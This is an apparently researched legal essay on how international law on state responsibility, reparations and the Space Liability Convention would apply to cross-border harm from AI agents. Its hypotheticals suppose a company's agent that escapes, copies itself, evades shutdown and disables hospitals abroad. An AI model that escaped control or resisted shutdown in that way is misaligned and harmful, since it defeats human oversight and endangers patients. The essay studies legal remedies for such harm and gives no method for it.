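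In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about two mills that Uruguay had authorised on their shared river. The International Court of Justice held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that significantly damage another state's environment. This involves adopting suitable rules and enforcing them against public and private operators. If a project might cause significant harm across a border, the state must also have the project's environmental impact assessed. Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had neglected its duty to prevent pollution. The Court found that Uruguay had breached the two states' treaty by approving the mills without first informing and consulting Argentina, but it awarded no money for this.

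The International Law Commission set out the duty more fully in 2001, in separate articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities. These Prevention Articles cover lawful activities that risk significant cross-border harm "through their physical consequences". A low probability of disastrous harm is enough, and many researchers describe the risk from advanced AI in those terms. Under the articles, the state should require prior authorisation for such activities, base it on a risk assessment, and notify and consult the states that might be harmed. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, although parts of them reflect existing law.

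### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) explains that the Court found the duty to prevent environmental harm applies even to a global process with countless contributors. Some governments had argued that it covered only direct harm from one country to another. States must use due diligence, and the more probable and serious the harm, the more they must do to prevent it.

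Foster calls the obligation to regulate private actors the opinion's "golden thread". ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* quotes the key passage, under which a state may be responsible for failing to adopt the laws and regulations needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. Licences and subsidies for fossil fuels may also be wrongful. The state breaches the duty by failing to control the emissions, so the emissions themselves need not be the state's conduct.

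State B could adapt this passage, since State A licensed the company, perhaps subsidised its data centres, and passed no law on agents that can copy themselves. But the Court was addressing a danger on which scientists overwhelmingly agree and a duty that governments generally accepted. It also declined to discuss what states might owe for harmful acts that international law does not prohibit. If State A took reasonable care, the opinion gives State B no basis for a claim. Advisory opinions are also not binding, though courts and governments give them considerable weight.

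### Does the duty cover software?

State A would answer that *Pulp Mills* and the climate opinion concern the environment, and that a hospital's computer network is not part of it. The Prevention Articles would not help State B much, because under the Commission's commentary the activity must have a physical quality and the harm must result from that quality. A store of explosives qualifies because it might blow up, while a country's monetary policy does not, however much damage it does abroad. Training an AI model uses a great deal of electricity and hardware, but these did not cause the deaths in State B.

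State B would rely instead on *Corfu Channel*, which protects the rights of other states generally. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts. A later group explained in 2021 that a state should take reasonable steps within its capacity to end such activity. Both groups called this a voluntary norm. Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland and France say that due diligence in cyberspace is a binding obligation, while Britain, Israel and the United States say that state practice has not yet established one.

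*Corfu Channel* also fits an accident less well than an attack. If a criminal gang runs a cyber operation from State A and the government knows, the situation closely resembles the mines. But a company that loses control of its agent by mistake may not be doing anything "contrary to the rights" of State B, because companies do not owe State B a duty to respect its sovereignty. State B could reply that the same conduct would violate its rights if a state did it, and many lawyers who support due diligence in cyberspace make this argument.

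Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers the law on cross-border AI harm underdeveloped, which seems right. A tribunal would probably still be willing to apply some duty of prevention if people died and State A knew of the danger, because a death in a hospital is physical harm whatever caused it. It would have less reason to do so for financial losses alone.

### What State A would have to do in version 3

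Due diligence depends on what a government knew, or should have known, and on what it could have done. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide even though the killings were not its conduct. Serbia had a lot of influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use it to prevent the killings. That duty came from the Genocide Convention, but the reasoning is useful for AI harm because a government usually has even more influence over a company on its own territory.

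Suppose the company's agent escapes on Monday. State A's cyber agency detects it on Tuesday but says nothing, because a warning would reveal how the agency monitors foreign networks. The hospitals fail on Thursday. State B would have a strong complaint that State A gave no warning for two days, much as Albania failed to warn the British ships.

It would be harder to show that State A should have regulated the company better before the escape. A tribunal would probably look for measures such as these:

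- a requirement to assess dangerous agents before release, with officials who are able to check the assessment;
- enforcement against companies that ignore the requirement;
- a way to cut off a runaway agent's computing power;
- a plan for warning other countries.

Luo (2026) concentrates on computing power. An agent has to run on computers somewhere, and the companies that rent out those computers can identify customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and restrict access. Luo suggests that governments could meet their duty partly by regulating these companies, with stricter rules where the harm would be more serious or more likely, or where the company has more knowledge and control. The companies would owe their duties under State A's law, not directly under international law.

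No treaty specifies how much of this is enough, and a government can choose its own methods. A country with a small budget and no AI industry would not need the same system as one that hosts the leading developers. The clearest breach would be a failure to act on a specific warning, such as a government laboratory's report that this company's agent could copy itself and evade shutdown. Governments may then prefer not to look for such dangers. The "should have known" standard limits this tactic, but it is much harder to prove what a government would have discovered if it had looked than to produce a report that it ignored.

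### Is there already a duty to regulate AI that might cause extinction?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go much further, arguing that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because the technology might cause human extinction, even though experts disagree about whether the danger is real.

Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Druzin and colleagues regard this as a general principle of international law that now extends beyond the environment. They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from private companies as well as officials. The UN Human Rights Committee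 said in 2019 that this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats, and it endorsed precaution for environmental dangers.

Their footnotes cite much of the evidence against their argument. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general or customary law. In 2011 a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal saw a "trend" towards customary status, which implies that the principle did not yet have it. At least one scholar they cite thinks that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. There is also disagreement about whether it requires governments to act or merely permits them to.

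The human rights cases are of limited help. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible after methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of that danger two years earlier. No government has received such a specific warning about extinction from AI. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered the threat that rising seas would pose to islanders in 10 to 15 years. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them.

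Foreign victims have an additional problem, because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that jurisdiction can include people abroad who are harmed by activities on the state's territory. The European Court of Human Rights refused in 2024 to extend it to people abroad affected by a state's greenhouse gas emissions. The jurisdiction requirement is a serious obstacle for the families in State B, but it matters less for extinction, which would also kill everyone in State A.

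Druzin and colleagues defend AI regulation against critics who object that it would sacrifice large and fairly certain benefits to avoid a speculative danger. They reply that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, supports precaution against catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not show that states have already accepted a legal duty to regulate.

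A more modest version of their claim is easier to defend. If many experts warn of a catastrophe, a state arguably has to investigate and monitor the danger. The chamber's 2011 opinion supports this, because it held that due diligence applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state can breach a duty to assess risk even if no harm has occurred. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica should have assessed the effects of a road it built beside a river on its border with Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm.

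A duty to license or halt the most advanced AI projects is much harder to find in existing law. Druzin and colleagues do not specify what form regulation should take, so a government with a modest testing programme could say it already complies. Their argument might still help State B in version 3 by making it harder for State A to excuse its inaction by citing scientific disagreement.

### Force majeure and necessity

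If State B proves attribution and breach, State A could still argue that special circumstances excused it.

Force majeure excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet the obligation. The usual example is a storm that blows a military aircraft into another country's airspace. Article 23 excludes the defence if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state accepted the risk. In version 1, State A could argue that its agent became as uncontrollable as a storm, but the defence would almost certainly fail because State A's own agency built and released the agent. The defence would be more plausible in version 3 if an earthquake had cut State A's communications just as it was trying to warn State B.

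A state can plead necessity if it could have complied but chose not to because of a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest. Under Article 25, the unlawful act must be the only way to protect that interest and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the injured state. The state pleading necessity must also not have contributed to the danger.

Suppose State A says it launched the agent to stop a third country from building an AI system that threatened humanity. It would have to show nothing else would have worked, and State B could reply that keeping its hospitals open was an essential interest too. The danger would also have to be well established. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997), Hungary had abandoned work on a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia because it feared environmental damage. The International Court of Justice rejected its plea of necessity, mainly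 because the dangers were too uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. So an uncertain danger would not excuse State A's attack, even if it might justify precautionary regulation within State A.

State B might have more use for this defence. If the only way to save its patients was to break into servers in State A and shut the agent down, State B could plead necessity for that intrusion, even in version 3, where State A may have done nothing wrong.

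Neither defence excuses a breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression. Under Article 27, a state whose plea succeeds may still have to compensate others for their material losses. Hungary accepted that it would have had to compensate its partner even if its plea had succeeded. The 2001 Articles do not say when State A would have to pay such compensation, or how much.

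## Claims between states: courts, causation and compensation

A claim between governments usually starts with a diplomatic note, and many never reach a court. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after planners had used out-of-date maps to locate a Yugoslav military agency. The United States paid $4.5 million to the families and the injured, and $28 million for the building. Because the planners relied on old data, the bombing is a closer parallel to the school in Minab than most court cases are, though China had far more influence in Washington than Iran has now.

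### Taking up a citizen's claim

State B can claim for its own losses, such as damage to public hospitals. It can also claim for injuries to its citizens and companies, a practice called diplomatic protection. The International Law Commission's 2006 articles on the subject set two main conditions. The victim must be a national of the claiming state, and must normally have tried the courts of the responsible state first. If 300 of the 2,000 dead were foreigners, their own governments would generally have to claim for them.

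Under the second condition, families could spend years in State A's courts and then lose because the government is immune. But the 2006 articles waive the condition where those courts offer no reasonable prospect of redress, or where the victim had no relevant connection with the responsible state when injured. A hospital patient in State B who had never dealt with State A should qualify for the second exception.

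The claim belongs to the government, which can decline to bring it, settle it cheaply or keep the money. The 2006 articles only recommend passing compensation on to the victims. The process can also be slow. In 1998 Guinea took up the case of Ahmadou Diallo, a businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled. Guinea eventually asked for about $11.6 million, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice awarded $95,000. The court had excluded the losses of his two companies because they had Congolese nationality, and it found little proof of his other financial losses.

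### Consent to be judged

The Court can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. They can consent in four ways:

- by agreeing to submit a particular dispute after it arises;
- by joining a treaty that sends disputes about its application to the Court;
- by making a general declaration that accepts the Court's authority over disputes with other states that have made one;
- by accepting a case after the other side has filed it.

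About 75 states have made general declarations, often with long lists of exceptions. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain has one in force.

| State | General declaration | Consent through treaties |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ended in 1986, after Nicaragua sued it | Some, but it has left several such arrangements since 2005 |
| China | None | Very little, because it usually opts out of these clauses |
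| Russia | None | Some, including the treaties on genocide and racial discrimination |
| United Kingdom | In force, with exceptions | Many treaties |
| France | Ended in 1974, after litigation over its nuclear tests | Some treaties, and it has accepted individual cases after a claimant filed them |

Britain's declaration excludes disputes with present and former Commonwealth members. It also excludes claims about nuclear weapons unless the other four permanent members have consented to the same case. Britain can add exceptions with immediate effect, so a government worried about claims over military AI could exclude those too.

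State B would therefore probably need a treaty. Claimants often have to bring a broad grievance under a treaty on a narrower subject. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine sued under the Genocide Convention, arguing that Russia had used false accusations of genocide as a pretext. In 2024 the Court agreed to decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide, but not whether the invasion was lawful.

Iran had more success over Flight 655. It sued the United States in 1989, mainly under aviation treaties, and the two governments settled in 1996, with $61.8 million going to the families of Iranian victims. The same treaties might cover an AI agent that brought down an airliner, but they would not cover one that shut down hospitals, and no treaty on AI sends disputes of this kind to the Court. Iran would have a similar problem over Minab, because its 1955 friendship treaty with the United States,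 which also let the Court hear disputes, ended in 2019.

The UN General Assembly could request an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change, without State A's consent, but such an opinion cannot order anyone to pay.

### *Monetary Gold* and absent states

Even when both parties have consented, the Court will not decide a case if it would first have to judge the conduct of a third state that has not consented. The rule comes from *Monetary Gold* (1954), which concerned gold belonging to Albania's national bank that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943. Britain claimed it as part payment of the damages Albania owed for the *Corfu Channel* mines. Italy claimed it because Albania had nationalised the bank, whose shares were mostly Italian. The Court declined to decide Italy's claim because it would have had to rule on whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania was not a party.

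Portugal lost on the same ground in 1995. It had sued Australia over a treaty with Indonesia that divided up the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied. The Court would have had to rule on whether Indonesia's presence was lawful, and Indonesia had not accepted the Court's authority.

AI systems often involve several countries, so this rule could matter a lot. Suppose State C knowingly gave State A an AI agent for an unlawful attack, and State C has accepted the Court's authority but State A has not. To show that State C helped with a wrongful act, State B needs the Court to find that State A committed one, and the Court cannot do that in State A's absence. Allies of the United States or China could benefit from this rule even if they have accepted the Court's authority.

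The rule has limits. In 1992 the Court let Nauru sue Australia alone over phosphate mining that Australia, Britain and New Zealand had overseen together, because it could judge Australia's conduct without first ruling on that of the other two. Australia settled the next year for A$107 million. State B might likewise sue State C for State C's own carelessness, such as letting the agent out of the country without a security check, because that claim would not depend on State A having acted unlawfully.

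### What Uganda had to pay

If State B found a court and proved a breach, State A would owe full reparation for the injury that the breach caused. The leading modern case on how judges set the amount concerns Uganda's war in the eastern DRC between 1998 and 2003. In 2005 the Court held that Uganda had violated the ban on force and, in the district of Ituri, its duties as an occupying power. The two governments could not agree on an amount, so the DRC returned to the Court and claimed more than $11 billion. The Court awarded $325 million, and UN's *DRC/Uganda* (2022) gives the breakdown.

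| Kind of damage | Claimed | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries, rape, child soldiers, displacement | $4.35 billion | $225 million |
| Property | $240 million | $40 million |
| Natural resources | $1.04 billion | $60 million |
| The wider economy | $5.71 billion | Nothing |
| Total | $11.35 billion | $325 million |

The DRC received about 3% of what it asked for. The causal link between breach and injury must be "sufficiently direct and certain". As the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* explains, the Court added that the required link may vary with the rule broken and the nature and extent of the injury.

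The International Court of Justice applied the causation requirement flexibly. In Ituri, which Uganda had occupied, Uganda had to pay for injuries, even those inflicted by others, unless it proved that its failures as an occupier had not caused them. Outside Ituri, the burden of proof stayed on the DRC. *Armed activities (judgment)* (2022) awarded nothing for damage by rebels there whom Uganda did not control, although Uganda could owe reparation for damage resulting from its unlawful support of other armed groups.

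Evidence was the other difficulty. The DRC claimed reparation for 180,000 civilian deaths but could not document most of them. The Court used UN reports and its own experts to estimate that Uganda owed reparation for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths. It then awarded one overall sum for each kind of damage, within the range the evidence suggested and with some allowance for fairness. This meant the DRC did not have to prove each death, which would have been impossible. But the judges did not explain how they got from their estimate to $225 million. Even if all of it had been for deaths, it would come to only $15,000–22,500 per death.

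The Court would not estimate every loss. It rejected the claim for deforestation because it could not measure the loss even approximately, according to the law firm Fietta's *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million*. The claim for damage to the wider economy failed for lack of a causal link. The Court left open whether international law should compensate such losses, but *The International Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v Uganda*, a case note, argues that it should because war affects an economy so deeply.

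The court also left open whether a state's poverty can reduce what it owes, because it thought Uganda could afford this sum, according to The Independent, a Ugandan news magazine. A small State A facing a $100 billion claim would raise that question.

Uganda had to pay five annual instalments of $65 million, starting in September 2022, with 6% interest on late payments. It paid the first on time and later made further payments. The last was due on 1 September 2026. Uganda had accepted the Court's authority in 1963, and by 2022 its army was fighting rebels alongside Congolese troops, so it had good reasons to cooperate that State A might lack.

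The victims have done less well. *The scandal of victims' funds in DRC* (2026), from the news site Justice Info, reports accusations of massive embezzlement at the Congolese fund that receives Uganda's money. Radio Okapi's *RDC : une première phase de réparations de 120 millions USD lancée* (2026) reports that the DRC announced a first phase of collective reparations in September 2026, worth $120 million. Four provinces will get $30 million each for public projects.

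Governments may eventually get clearer rules on amounts. The 2001 Articles contain little on this beyond a general duty to compensate for damage that restoring the earlier situation does not repair. According to an outline on a UN legal website, the International Law Commission had few recent awards to draw on when it took up compensation in the 1990s. It returned to the subject in 2025 (International Law Commission, *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*). Mārtiņš Paparinskis, who leads the project, produced a first report in March 2026. Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, praised the report in a July debate as a foundation for "the years to come", so State B is unlikely to have detailed rules soon.

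### An agent with several makers

Many AI systems are developed, modified and used by different parties. Suppose a company in State A trains a model, a firm in State C removes its safeguards, and State D's intelligence agency deploys it as an agent. The agent then shuts down a hospital in State B that had ignored a security update for six months.

State D could not avoid liability by arguing that others also caused the harm. The Court held that concurrent causes did not relieve Uganda of liability, and it refused to set the amount Uganda owed in proportion to its supposed influence over events in the DRC. It also accepted that one actor may sometimes have to pay for the whole injury, while in other situations several actors should each pay for a part, but it gave little guidance on how to tell these situations apart. State D, which launched the agent, could plausibly have to pay in full.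 The hospital's negligence might still reduce the award, since the 2001 Articles take account of the victim's contribution to the injury.

Claims against States A and C would depend on each state's own breaches. State A would argue that the firm in State C broke the causal chain when it removed the safeguards. This argument is much weaker if State A's duty was to stop companies from releasing dangerous models that others could easily modify, because the duty would then have been meant to guard against such modification.

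Causation is hardest to prove when the breach is a failure to act, as it would be in version 3. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the killings at Srebrenica. Bosnia received only that finding for this breach, and no compensation, because the Court could not conclude with enough certainty that Serbia would have averted the genocide if it had done what the law required.

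If State A detected the escaped agent on Tuesday and kept quiet until the hospitals failed on Thursday, State B could show that two days was long enough to disconnect the hospitals. State B would find it much harder to show what would have happened if State A had passed a better law three years earlier. The company might have ignored the law, or passed a safety test that missed the problem. State B would want the rule from Ituri, which would make State A prove that its failure made no difference. But the Court based that rule on Uganda's position as an occupying power, and licensing a company gives a government much less control than occupying a district.

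State B would at least have better records than the DRC. Hospitals keep files on deaths, and network logs may show what the agent did. Factories could document lost production, but a claim for the power cut's effect on national output would probably fail, as the DRC's largest claim did.

### How Iraq came to pay $52.4 billion

The largest modern payment for a wrong between states came through the UN Security Council rather than a court. After a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Council declared Iraq liable for all direct losses from its invasion, including environmental damage. Iraq had little choice but to accept this as a condition of the ceasefire. The Council set up the UN Compensation Commission and financed it from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, at first up to 30% and later much less.

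The Commission received about 2.7 million claims, for a total of $352.5 billion. It worked more like an insurance office than a court. It paid fixed sums on fairly simple proof, such as $2,500 for a person who had fled Iraq or Kuwait, and examined large corporate claims more closely. Iraq could comment on some claims but did not have the rights of a defendant. The Commission awarded $52.4 billion, about 15% of the total claimed, and Iraq finished paying in January 2022.

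A similar office could handle millions of small claims after a long power cut far better than the International Court of Justice. The Kuwait scheme's fairness is more debatable, since ordinary Iraqis had not chosen the invasion but bore much of the cost while living under severe sanctions.

Sanctions have also produced payment without a commission. In 2003 Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 people killed in the 1988 Lockerbie airline bombing. Most of the money depended on the UN and the United States lifting sanctions. Without such pressure, a state may not keep a promise to pay. Eritrea and Ethiopia agreed in 2000 to let a commission settle claims from their war, but neither paid the other after the final awards in 2009.

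The Council could act against Iraq and Libya because no permanent member used its veto to protect them. Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, but although the Council has the power to enforce the Court's judgments, the United States vetoed a resolution that called on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government and while the United States was offering aid. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members, so the Council could not act against them as it did against Iraq.

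### Ukraine's claims without a fund

Russia can block any such scheme for Ukraine in the Security Council, so Ukraine's supporters have built one outside it. In 2023 members of the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, created a Register of Damage to collect claims and evidence. It had received 195,000 claims by 30 September 2026 (Powers, 2026, *Europe's compensation register for Russia's victims in Ukraine now fully operational*). All 43 categories of claim are now open, from the death of a relative to environmental damage.

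The next stage is a Claims Commission in The Hague, which will decide how much each claimant should receive. To begin work, the commission needs 25 ratifications of its treaty and enough money. ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026) reports that 40 countries and the European Union had signed the treaty by 1 October 2026, but only nine of those countries and the EU had ratified it. The Russian news site Lenta.ru's *ЕС и 39 стран захотели присоединиться к спецтрибуналу против России* (2026) reports that in late November the Council of Europe's secretary general said 13 ratifications were still missing, which implies that 12 were in place.

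| | Kuwait | Ukraine, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Security Council resolution that bound Iraq | Treaty among other states |
| Responsible state's position | Accepted under pressure after defeat | Russia has not joined |
| Claims | 2.7 million | 195,000 by September |
| Source of money | Iraqi oil revenue | No compensation fund yet |
| Paid to claimants | $52.4 billion | Nothing |

The Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* allows Russia to join under certain conditions, and Russia would then bear the Commission's costs. Until then, the Commission can calculate what Russia owes but cannot collect it.

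### The immobilised Russian assets

The obvious source of money is the reserves of Russia's central bank, which Western governments immobilised after the 2022 invasion. Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions, had €204 billion of Russian state assets in September 2026 (Powers, 2026, *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*). This is less than half of the $588 billion that the World Bank estimates Ukraine's reconstruction will cost.

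In December 2025 EU leaders considered using Russia's frozen assets to back a loan to Ukraine, but Belgium objected to the legal and financial risks. The EU borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead. Ukraine has to repay this loan only once it receives reparations from Russia, and the EU reserves the right to use the assets for the debt in the meantime, as Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets* reports. The EU also made the freeze indefinite. Lifting it now requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia challenges EU decision to indefinitely freeze sovereign assets*, all the members previously had to renew the freeze every six months, so a single government could have ended it by refusing.

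So far the EU has taken only the profits that Euroclear and similar companies earn on the blocked cash. These profits had reached €8 billion by August 2026, according to *EU receives €1.4 billion in revenue from immobilised Russian assets* from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The money supports Ukraine's government and does not go to people with claims in the Register.

Russia's central bank has challenged both the freeze and the loan rules in the EU's General Court, partly on grounds of sovereign immunity. It also sued Euroclear in Moscow for 18.2 trillion roubles, about $256 billion, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026). The American news site WTOP reported that the central bank welcomed the Moscow court's decision and that Euroclear planned to appeal.

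The argument over Russia's frozen assets resumed in autumn 2026. On 18 November the European Commission proposed lending Ukraine another €45 billion, and the next day Euroclear told the European Parliament that no one had yet found a way to use the assets without endangering financial stability. Shandra (2026) reported in *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table* that the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said the assets would stay out of negotiations over the bloc's 2028–2034 budget.

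### Countermeasures

The legal case for immobilising the reserves rests largely on the law of countermeasures. Under the 2001 Articles, an injured state may suspend some of its obligations towards a state that has wronged it, to press that state to stop and make reparation. The response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

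A freeze fits these conditions fairly well because the EU can give the reserves back if Russia pays. Confiscation is hard to reconcile with them because it is meant to be permanent. Supporters of confiscation reply that Russia already owes Ukraine far more than the reserves are worth, so Russia would just be paying part of its debt. This is a reasonable moral argument, but governments would be enforcing a debt that no court or commission has yet calculated.

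It is also unclear which states may take countermeasures. Ukraine is the injured state, but most of the money is in the EU. The 2001 Articles deliberately left open whether other states may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Estonia has said they may do so in response to cyber operations, while France has said they may not. Russia's aggression violated an obligation owed to all states, which strengthens the case for a collective response. State B's allies would have a weaker case if State A had only been careless with an AI agent.

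State B itself could freeze any reserves that State A's central bank kept there. It would normally have to demand reparation, give notice and offer to negotiate first, but it could act at once if State A might otherwise move the money. If State A held $30 billion in State B, freezing it would put far more pressure on State A than the families could by trying to have an office block seized.

A state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so if the agent turned out to have come from another country, State B would have wronged State A. In version 3, State B would also need good evidence that State A itself had breached a duty, because a private company's accident alone would not justify freezing the government's money.

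Countermeasures could also give State A a reason to accept a court's authority. State B must suspend them if the wrongful conduct has ended and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can make binding decisions, provided State A cooperates in good faith. State A might therefore agree to arbitration it would otherwise refuse, in order to get its $30 billion back.

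## How the 1972 Space Liability Convention works and how it has been used

Under the general rules, State B has to prove that State A broke a duty and then find a court with jurisdiction over State A. The Space Liability Convention removes the need to prove a breach when a space object causes damage on the ground, but only partly solves the problem of finding a court. It entered into force on 1 September 1972, and about 100 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China.

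### Why rival powers accepted it

The United States raised the subject of liability in a proposal to the UN committee on outer space on 8 June 1962, according to *SPS International Agreements*. In April 1963 the Soviet Union proposed its own principle, that a state active in space would be responsible for damage to foreign states and their citizens. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty then made launching states liable for damage but, as Pedrazzi (2008) points out in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, it did not settle whether they would have any defence. Governments did not agree on the details until 1971.

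Robson (1980) explains in *Soviet Legal Approach to Space Law Issues at the United Nations* that Moscow wanted treaties on space because Soviet lawyers distrusted customary law, much of which had formed before the Soviet Union could influence it. Space gave them a chance to help write the rules from the beginning. The negotiations also carried little risk for either superpower, because the UN committee worked by consensus, which let each block rules it disliked, and other governments tended to go along once the two had agreed.

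The likely cost was low too. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) cites a 1972 US Senate staff report that listed 44 space incidents, and a 1979 newspaper article that said the only casualty so far was a Cuban cow. Some lawyers worried about a fully fuelled rocket crashing soon after launch, but nothing like that had yet happened to another country. *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (Perry, 2025) adds that the negotiators were thinking mainly of fragments from foreign governments' spacecraft landing on their own territory. In that situation, each superpower could as easily be the victim as the launcher.

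Governments found it harder to agree on how much a launching state should pay and whether anyone could order it to pay. According to Robson, the Soviet Union refused to let the International Court of Justice govern its space activities. The draft Convention instead provided for a claims commission, whose awards would be recommendations unless both sides agreed to be bound by them.

Canada wanted to add a clause that would let states declare in advance that they would treat awards as binding. The UN General Assembly's *International Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1971) records that the draft's sponsors, who included both superpowers, mentioned such declarations only in the accompanying resolution. On 11 November 1971 the Assembly's First Committee approved the draft by 90 votes to none, with Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden abstaining. Several states, mostly European, have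 since made the declaration, but the United States, Russia and China have not. The superpowers probably found it much easier to accept a strict duty to pay because no judge could enforce it against them.

### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose Russia launches a French government satellite from Kazakhstan, and part of the rocket falls on a clinic in Brazil and kills six people. All four countries have joined the Convention.

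Brazil must show damage that Article I covers: death, injury, other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. The deaths and the ruined clinic clearly qualify. A nearby factory that lost a week's production because the police closed the road probably could not recover its losses, since Perry reads the text as excluding purely economic loss. It is unclear whether the Convention covers mental anguish.

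Brazil must also identify a launching state, and here there are three. Russia launched the satellite, France procured the launch, and Kazakhstan provided the territory. Article I counts component parts and the rocket as part of the space object, so it makes no difference which piece fell. An attempted launch also counts as a launch. Selling the satellite would not end France's liability. Perry notes that launching states may therefore want control over such sales, and Austria and Denmark require operators to get permission for them.

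Article II makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the surface of the earth or to aircraft in flight. Brazil has to prove only that the object came from this launch and caused the damage, not that Russia built the rocket carelessly.

Article VI of the Convention allows one narrow defence. A launching state can reduce or escape its liability if it proves that the damage resulted from gross negligence, or a deliberate act, by the claimant state or the people it represents. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. If Brazilian officials found a leaking fuel tank in a schoolyard and left it there for a month, the launching states might not have to pay for children who fell ill. The defence is unavailable if the damage resulted from activities by the launching state that violated international law, such as putting a nuclear weapon into orbit.

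The standard is different in space, where Article III requires fault:

| What happens | Standard of liability |
|---|---|
| Debris hits the ground or an aircraft in flight | Absolute |
| One state's satellite damages another's in orbit | Fault |
| The collision drops debris on a third state | Absolute, for both states in the collision |
| The collision damages a third state's satellite | Fault of either state in the collision |

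Unlike satellite operators, people on the ground have done nothing to expose themselves to the risk. But the fault standard has been hard to apply. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite collided with a working American one and created more than 2,200 tracked fragments, yet neither state made a claim under the Convention. Pedrazzi observes that activities in orbit have no clear standards of care. A victim may also not know whose fragment caused the damage. In *The Limits of Liability*, an essay on debris, the law student Akilimali (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million pieces measure at least a centimetre, while surveillance networks track fewer than 37,000 objects.

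Under Article V, states that launch together are jointly and severally liable, so Brazil can demand the whole sum from any of the three. If Brazil chose France as the most likely to pay, France could then ask Russia and Kazakhstan for their shares under whatever agreement the three had made. When debris from a collision hits a third state, Article IV divides the compensation between the launching states of the two satellites according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was at fault. The third state can collect the full sum from either side without waiting for that division.

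### Who may claim, and by when

Article VII excludes harm to the launching state's own nationals, to foreigners taking part in the operation, and to foreigners near the launch or recovery site at that state's invitation. If a French nurse and a Brazilian nurse both died in the clinic, the Convention would make France pay for the Brazilian nurse's death but not the French nurse's.

Only states can claim under the Convention, as in diplomatic protection, but the Convention is more flexible about which state can do so. If the victim's state of nationality does not claim, the state where the damage occurred may. If neither claims, the state where the victim permanently lived may. Brazil could therefore include a Portuguese patient in its claim if Portugal did not act.

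A state must present its claim within one year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. If it did not know these facts, the year runs from when it learned of them or should have done. The deadline applies even if the full extent of the damage is not yet known, but the state can revise its claim until one year after the full extent is known. The claim goes through diplomatic channels. A state without diplomatic relations with the launching state can ask another government or the UN Secretary-General to pass the claim on.

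Article XI removes the usual requirement to sue in the responsible state's courts first, which could save Brazil years. Victims may still sue there, but Brazil cannot bring a claim under the Convention for the same damage while their case is pending.

Under Article XII, the launching state must restore the victim to the condition that would have existed without the damage. The Convention sets no maximum for compensation. It gives no method for valuing a life and refers only to international law and "the principles of justice and equity". Perry expects countries to disagree about amounts and thinks the Convention rules out punitive damages.

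### A commission that can only recommend

If negotiations have not settled the claim within a year after Brazil gives notice that it has submitted its documents, either side can demand a Claims Commission. Each side appoints one member, and together they choose a chair. If they cannot agree on a chair within four months, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one within another two months. A launching state cannot stop the process by refusing to appoint its member, because the chair can then decide the case alone.

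The Commission normally has a year to reach a decision, so Brazil could have an award about two and a half years after it submitted its documents. In the case about Uganda's war, the DRC waited just over 16 years after the judgment against Uganda for the court to set the compensation.

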